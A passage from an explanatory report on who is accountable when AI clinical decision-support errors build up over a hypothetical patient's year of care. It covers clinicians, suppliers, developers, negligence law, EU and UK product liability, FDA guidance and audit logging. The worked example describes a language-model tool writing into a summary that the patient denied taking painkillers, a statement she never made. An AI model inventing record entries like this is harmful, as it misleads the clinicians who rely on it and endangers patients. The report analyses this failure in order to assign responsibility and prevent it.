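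| Vendor updates | Note the version and ask for advance notice | Test new versions on shared cases |
| Differences between groups | Ask which patients struggle with the software | Compare outcomes in large enough groups |
| Switching off | Stop using it and return to the usual process | Stop it at every site |

A practice would need less than two hours a month to read ten patients' records at ten minutes each. Reviewers would learn more from ten patients' records covering a full year, like Mrs Pryce's, than from 100 separate recommendations, because they could see how an old assumption affected later decisions. They should include some patients for whom the software recommended nothing, since a list of recommendations would not show omissions.

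A practice cannot make a vendor hand over its test results or data from other customers, but a large health system can write this requirement into a contract, and a regulator may be able to impose it. Utah's planned network of outside evaluators could give small practices an assessment they could not afford themselves.

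## Who is accountable when a sequence goes wrong

In another version of Mrs Pryce's year, she is already taking ibuprofen for her knee in January, but nobody asks about painkillers. The language-model tool in the practice's record system writes "no regular painkillers" in her summary, although she never said so, and the first doctor signs the note. In April, the nurse practitioner accepts the tool's plan to raise her ramipril and add empagliflozin. By August, her filtration has fallen to 51. The tool attributes this to the two drugs and suggests retesting in December, and the second doctor agrees. In December, her filtration is 24, and the first doctor sends her to hospital with a kidney injury.

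People use the word "accountability" for four different questions about such a case.

| Question | Who usually settles it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Who is morally responsible? | The people involved and those who judge them | Blame, an apology or an excuse |
| Who must explain? | Employers and professional regulators | An honest account to Mrs Pryce |
| Who pays? | Courts, insurers and indemnity schemes | Compensation |
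| Who must fix the system? | The practice, its suppliers and device regulators | Changed software or procedures |

The first doctor may owe Mrs Pryce an explanation without deserving all the blame, and an insurer may pay even though it did nothing wrong. If the insurer pays but nobody tells the developer, the tool can produce the same fabricated answer for the next patient.

### What each party could have done

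The first doctor, who was in the room in January, was the only clinician who could have known that nobody had asked about painkillers. That doctor would have caught the error by reading the summary before signing it.

The nurse practitioner received a note that was already signed, so had less reason to doubt it. But raising the ramipril dose is a good time to ask about painkillers such as ibuprofen.

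The second doctor had a warning sign, because filtration had fallen by 25% since January, more than the slight dip the two drugs would explain. But the tool's explanation was plausible, and the summary seemed to rule out the main alternative.

The practice chose the tool, set the length of appointments and decided whether anyone would check the summaries, but it could not inspect the model. The record-system supplier decided what appeared on the screen and could have shown that the line about painkillers came from the software, not the patient. The AI developer never saw Mrs Pryce, but it could have measured how often the model recorded denials that patients had not made, and trained it to leave the field blank in those cases. If the supplier had sent the model only part of the conversation, the supplier would share the fault.

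### The case for holding the signer responsible

The usual view is that the clinician who signs is responsible, because a clinician can examine the patient, ask questions and refuse the advice. Patients such as Mrs Pryce also need an identifiable person who can explain what happened and answer their questions. Supporters of this view add that clinicians will check less carefully if somebody else takes the blame.

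The argument works well for the first doctor, who signed a statement about a conversation they had just had. It is weaker for the other two, who signed new decisions without having seen how the earlier statement came about. The point about incentives is also limited, because clinicians already expect blame for mistakes and still miss many of the software's errors.

Habli, Lawton and Porter set out the main objection in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020). Many philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they have control over it and understand it and its likely consequences well enough. Losing control through recklessness is no excuse, and neither is ignorance through negligence.

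They apply these conditions to the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system for treating sepsis in intensive care that researchers had tested only on past records. A doctor who uses it makes the final choice but can't change, and often can't find out, how the system reaches its recommendation. The system may recommend more fluid because nobody can record how much a patient loses through the skin and breath, even when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much fluid.

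Habli and colleagues argue that calling such a system "advisory" puts doctors in a dilemma. They can work out their own answer every time, in which case the software adds little, or accept its answer without really knowing the reasons for it.

Checking everything afresh takes more work when decisions come in a sequence. Suppose the software makes one recommendation per visit and each depends on all the earlier ones. Rechecking them all every time takes one check at the first visit, two at the second and so on, which adds up to 10 checks over four visits and 210 over 20.

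Doctors are already responsible for acting on potassium results, though few could explain the chemistry of the test. But a laboratory tests its methods against known samples and can state their error rate, while the practice had no figure for how often its summaries contained invented lines.

A better reply is that the second doctor could have found the error without understanding the model, by asking Mrs Pryce what she took for her knee. The objection excuses her clinicians only in part, because they could have asked for the missing fact even though they did not control the software. How far it excuses each of them depends on how much reason they had to ask, and the second doctor had more reason than the nurse practitioner.

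Habli and colleagues want to include AI developers and safety engineers in the assessment of moral responsibility, while accepting that none of these people fully meets the traditional conditions for it either. They do not conclude that nobody is responsible. Their paper does not cover legal liability.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

In 2024, Lawton, Habli, Porter and others warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", bearing the legal consequences of advice they could not control or properly understand. In Mrs Pryce's case, the developer could point to its terms, which require a clinician to check every output, and the supplier could point to the signature.

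Clinicians are often protected from the cost of negligence claims. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence, and since 2019 a state scheme has covered negligence claims arising from NHS general practice in England. The clinician may still face a complaint, an investigation by a professional regulator and the distress of having harmed a patient, while the developer may face none of these.

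Clinicians cannot always stop using a tool they distrust. In the Texas focus groups that Ulizio and colleagues held in 2025, one health care provider saw no way for users to turn off some of the models.

The warning is most convincing when clinicians must check a recommendation but lack the time or information to do so. If a recommendation takes five minutes to check and the practice allows one, the clinician's signature is mainly a record of who was on duty.

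### Shared and enterprise liability

Under shared liability, everyone who contributed to the harm bears part of the cost. Supporters argue that this matches how control is divided, since the supplier can change the screen and only the clinician can question the patient. Critics say that a small share of the liability gives nobody much reason to act, and that an injured patient would have to pursue six parties. The law can deal with the second problem by letting the patient recover full compensation from one party, which then claims contributions from the others.

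Enterprise liability places the cost on the organisation that provides the care, whichever employee made the mistake. Mrs Pryce would claim from the practice without having to show which of the three clinicians was careless. The practice would then have a financial reason to audit summaries, allow time for checking and buy safer software.

Enterprise liability, under which the organisation always pays, might make clinicians less careful, though they would still answer to their regulator. The more serious objection is that a small practice can't inspect a language model or afford to pay a large claim. Enterprise liability would therefore suit a large health system better, unless small practices had insurance and a right to recover money from their suppliers.

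Economists would also ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the supplier could make its summary mark every unasked question for £50,000, or £50 for each of the 1,000 practices using its system. If clinicians instead asked every long-term patient about painkillers at every visit, a practice with 2,000 such patients would spend about 67 hours a year on it, assuming four visits each and 30 seconds per question. A single change by a supplier will often cost less than thousands of repeated checks. Clinicians would still have to ask the marked questions, so the supplier's change would reduce their responsibility without removing it.

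In *Artificial intelligence in primary care*, Zhang, Mohindroo and colleagues (2025) argue that responsibility should be divided between clinicians, institutions and developers so that patients always have someone to claim compensation from. They call the current situation an "accountability vacuum", which overstates the problem because negligence and product liability law already apply to many of these cases. But nobody knows how courts will divide responsibility.

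### What health care staff think

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 staff at one NHS hospital trust in the English West Midlands. Twenty-eight thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it. At least 11 held both views, since the two groups total 51.

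A doctor can reasonably feel morally responsible for an error and want to explain it to the patient, yet expect the developer to help pay and to repair the software, because these are four separate questions. One doctor in the study, who signs the treatment orders, asked how much of the blame for wrong advice would fall on the developers.

The participants included only six doctors and two nurses, and many of the others worked in laboratories. The researchers interviewed no patients.

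Ulizio and colleagues found similar disagreement in their Texas focus groups. One provider argued that a health system is accountable if it installs a model and doesn't notice when it breaks six months later. Others thought that sharing responsibility would leave patients unsure who was in charge of their care. A bioethicist said that if the provider is not responsible, then the AI is, but this leaves out the people who built, bought and monitored the software. One clinician thought looking for someone to blame was unproductive and preferred to focus on preventing the next error.

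The published comments on this question came from a group of eight people, only two of whom were providers. Both studies took place mainly in hospitals, and neither included questions about an error that persisted across several visits.

### Negligence and professional duties

To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to prove that a clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused harm as a result. In England, clinicians meet the standard if they act as a responsible body of fellow professionals would, provided that the practice has a logical basis. In the United States, the law varies by state, but courts usually compare the clinician with a reasonably competent one in the same field.

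A court would apply the standard to each of Mrs Pryce's clinicians separately. An expert witness might say that a competent nurse can rely on a colleague's signed summary, but that a competent doctor asks about painkillers when kidney filtration falls by a quarter. Mrs Pryce would also have to show that asking would have made a difference. If asking in August would have led her to stop ibuprofen before most of the damage happened, the causal link is strong.

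No court appears to have ruled on harm from an AI tool's assumption that several clinicians accepted in turn. The tools are also new, so courts have little settled practice to compare these clinicians with. As AI summaries become common, clinicians may find it easier to defend relying on them and harder to defend ignoring a correct warning.

The professional duties are clearer. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to keep clear records and be open with patients when something goes wrong. The first doctor can't meet the duty to explain by telling Mrs Pryce to contact the software company, though the doctor may need the company's help to find out where the line about painkillers came from. Staff in Nouis and colleagues' study wanted the Council to say more about responsibility for advice from AI.

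Texas has gone further on disclosure. Ulizio and colleagues report that a new state law requires health care workers to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis and to review AI-generated records closely. The January signature would matter even more under such a law.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

A patient who can't prove anyone was careless may still have a claim over a defective product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this no-fault liability to software, including cloud software, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update after that date can bring software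 under the new ones.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several parts of the directive bear on Mrs Pryce's case:

- **Warnings.** A warning can't make a defective product safe, so the instruction to check every output would not settle the matter.
- **Foreseeable mistakes.** Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including lapses of concentration. A patient could argue that clinicians foreseeably skim long summaries.
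- **Safety products.** If a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts in the assessment. This could apply to software sold to catch missed tests.
- **Other people's mistakes.** A manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because a third party's act or omission also contributed. The three clinicians' acceptance would therefore not reduce what the developer owes Mrs Pryce.

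The last rule addresses part of the "liability sink" worry, but only if the software was defective. A developer might argue that it supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The patient would reply that the software that produced the false statement was itself defective. Courts have yet to decide how to distinguish information from defective software when a language model is involved.

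The record-system supplier built the developer's model into its own product, so Mrs Pryce could claim from both. If a court awarded her €100,000, she could recover the whole sum from either one, and the supplier would have to pay it all if the developer went bankrupt. A practice that develops its own tool could count as a manufacturer too.

Mrs Pryce would normally have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The European Parliament and Council mention machine learning as one source of this difficulty and say that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

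A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use here, because developers already know that language models invent details. Liability normally ends ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

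The directive leaves claims against clinicians to national law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that countries were at different stages of adopting the directive, with Germany well advanced and Spain at an early stage. No court has yet had a chance to apply the new rules to a system like this one.

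Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets people harmed by AI obtain evidence, rely on a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and claim directly from liability insurers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers disagree about whether to bring back separate AI liability rules.

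### When American regulators treat advice as a device

In the United States, some decision support falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. To be exempt, software must meet all four conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), which gives the agency's current interpretation of the law.

| Condition | How it applies to a tool like Mrs Pryce's |
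|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Separate HbA1c results are acceptable, but continuous glucose readings are not |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Notes and laboratory results qualify |
| It supports a clinician's decision without replacing or directing it | A list of next steps qualifies, but advice given directly to patients does not |
| The clinician can independently review the basis for the advice | Doubtful if the summary hides where a statement came from |

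The exemption clearly covers software for many single steps in primary care. The FDA's examples include reminders for HbA1c tests and a list of next steps for a patient with prediabetes. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Software that advises patients directly, like AMIE or Doctronic's, is outside the exemption, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

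The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to a sequence. The FDA recommends describing in plain language how the developer built and tested the software, identifying the information it uses, and telling the clinician about missing or unexpected data. In August, the tool could list "no regular painkillers" as an input and seem to comply, since the entry would not look missing or unexpected. To review the real basis for the advice, the second doctor would need to know that the software had written that line in January.

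The guidance gives 32 examples of software that counts as a device, and none involves advice built on the tool's own earlier output. The closest example is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which counts as a device partly because it does not show what it took from the medical record or which variables influenced its advice. By the same reasoning, a tool that hides its earlier assumptions should fail the fourth condition, but the FDA has not said so.

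The agency also assesses software function by function, and one product can contain both device functions and exempt ones. A reminder, a summary and a list of options might each qualify as exempt even though the danger comes from how they work together.

Urgency may also affect whether a product counts as a device. The FDA considers that clinicians can't independently review advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision, because automation bias increases when time is short. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "time-critical". Most steps in Mrs Pryce's care can wait a day, but a dangerously high potassium result can't, so the same product might be exempt at one visit and a device at the next.

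The guidance is not legally binding, and a court could read the statute differently. Exempt status also doesn't determine who pays damages, so Mrs Pryce's lawyers could still bring a negligence claim over a tool the FDA had never reviewed.

### Human oversight in Europe and safety rules in Britain

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment under EU device rules, which places it in the Act's high-risk category. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

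A practice that gave its doctors one minute for a five-minute check might struggle to show that it had provided that support. But these duties are not yet in force for medical devices. Mondaq reports that a July 2026 regulation postponed them to 2 August 2028. Existing device rules still apply.

In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment. Manufacturers must monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. These duties help establish who must fix the system, provided the practice tells the manufacturer what happened to Mrs Pryce.

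Two long-standing NHS standards in England also divide the safety work between the manufacturer of health software (DCB0129) and the organisation that introduces it (DCB0160). Both require a named clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer's log might include "the summary states a denial that the patient never made". The practice's log should then record who checks for such statements and when.

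Habli and colleagues object to safety cases that nobody changes after launch, because clinicians and patients adapt to the software in ways its developers did not foresee. If clinicians stop asking about painkillers because the summary usually covers them, a safety case that relies on clinicians checking is no longer sound. The practice would have to revise it using what it finds in daily use.

Britain has not yet changed its product liability law to match the EU's. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, opened a consultation in October on treating software and AI as products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to report late that year. British companies that sell software in the EU will still have to follow the EU's rules.

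### Records that can reconstruct a sequence

All four questions are hard to answer unless someone can establish what the software wrote and what each clinician saw. To do that, the practice would need at least five things for every recommendation, which this table shows for the August visit.

| Record | August entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model, instructions and settings in use that day | Whether an update introduced the error |
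| Inputs | Filtration of 68, 63 and 51, with dates; "no regular painkillers", written by the software in January | Whether the advice rested on a false or outdated fact |
| Advice shown | The exact text on the screen, and anything hidden behind a link | What the doctor could have noticed |
| Response | Accepted by the second doctor at 10.42 | Who made the decision |
| Reason | "Fall expected after April's changes" | Whether the doctor considered another cause |

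If the entries are linked between visits, a reviewer can trace the August advice back to the January summary. If there is also a transcript of the conversation, the reviewer can compare it with the summary and find that Mrs Pryce never mentioned painkillers. If the transcript instead showed that she had denied taking them, the software would have been right to record her answer, and the remaining question would be why nobody asked her again.

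The practice must keep the original output, because running the model again may produce different advice and the developer may have withdrawn the old version. An explanation that the model writes afterwards cannot replace that record. Storage is cheap, since a doctor who receives 120 recommendations a day, at 50 kilobytes each, would produce about 1.5 gigabytes in 250 working days. Protecting another large store of private medical information costs more.

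Clinicians' reasons take more effort to collect. Giving a ten-second reason for each of 120 recommendations a day would take 20 minutes, and hurried clinicians may type "agree" every time. A practice could ask for a reason only when a clinician rejects advice or accepts a risky change, such as a higher dose while kidney function is falling. Clinicians may also write defensively if they think the log exists mainly to blame them.

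The records have to be kept long enough to be available when an injury or claim arises. The AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Mrs Pryce was injured eleven months after her first visit, so a practice that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the one from January. Product claims can arise ten or even 25 years after a product goes on sale. Under the EU's product liability directive, courts must also presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires.

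The evidence will usually be in several places. The practice has the medical notes, the supplier knows what appeared on the screen, and the developer knows which model ran. In Germany, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), courts will be able to order third parties such as software providers to disclose evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. Elsewhere, a practice would be wise to secure access to this evidence in its contract.

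Logs also don't help if nobody reads them after an incident. An administrator told Nouis and colleagues that staff recorded every AI recommendation and whether anyone followed it. But clinicians at the same trust were concerned that these logs were not part of its process for investigating serious incidents.
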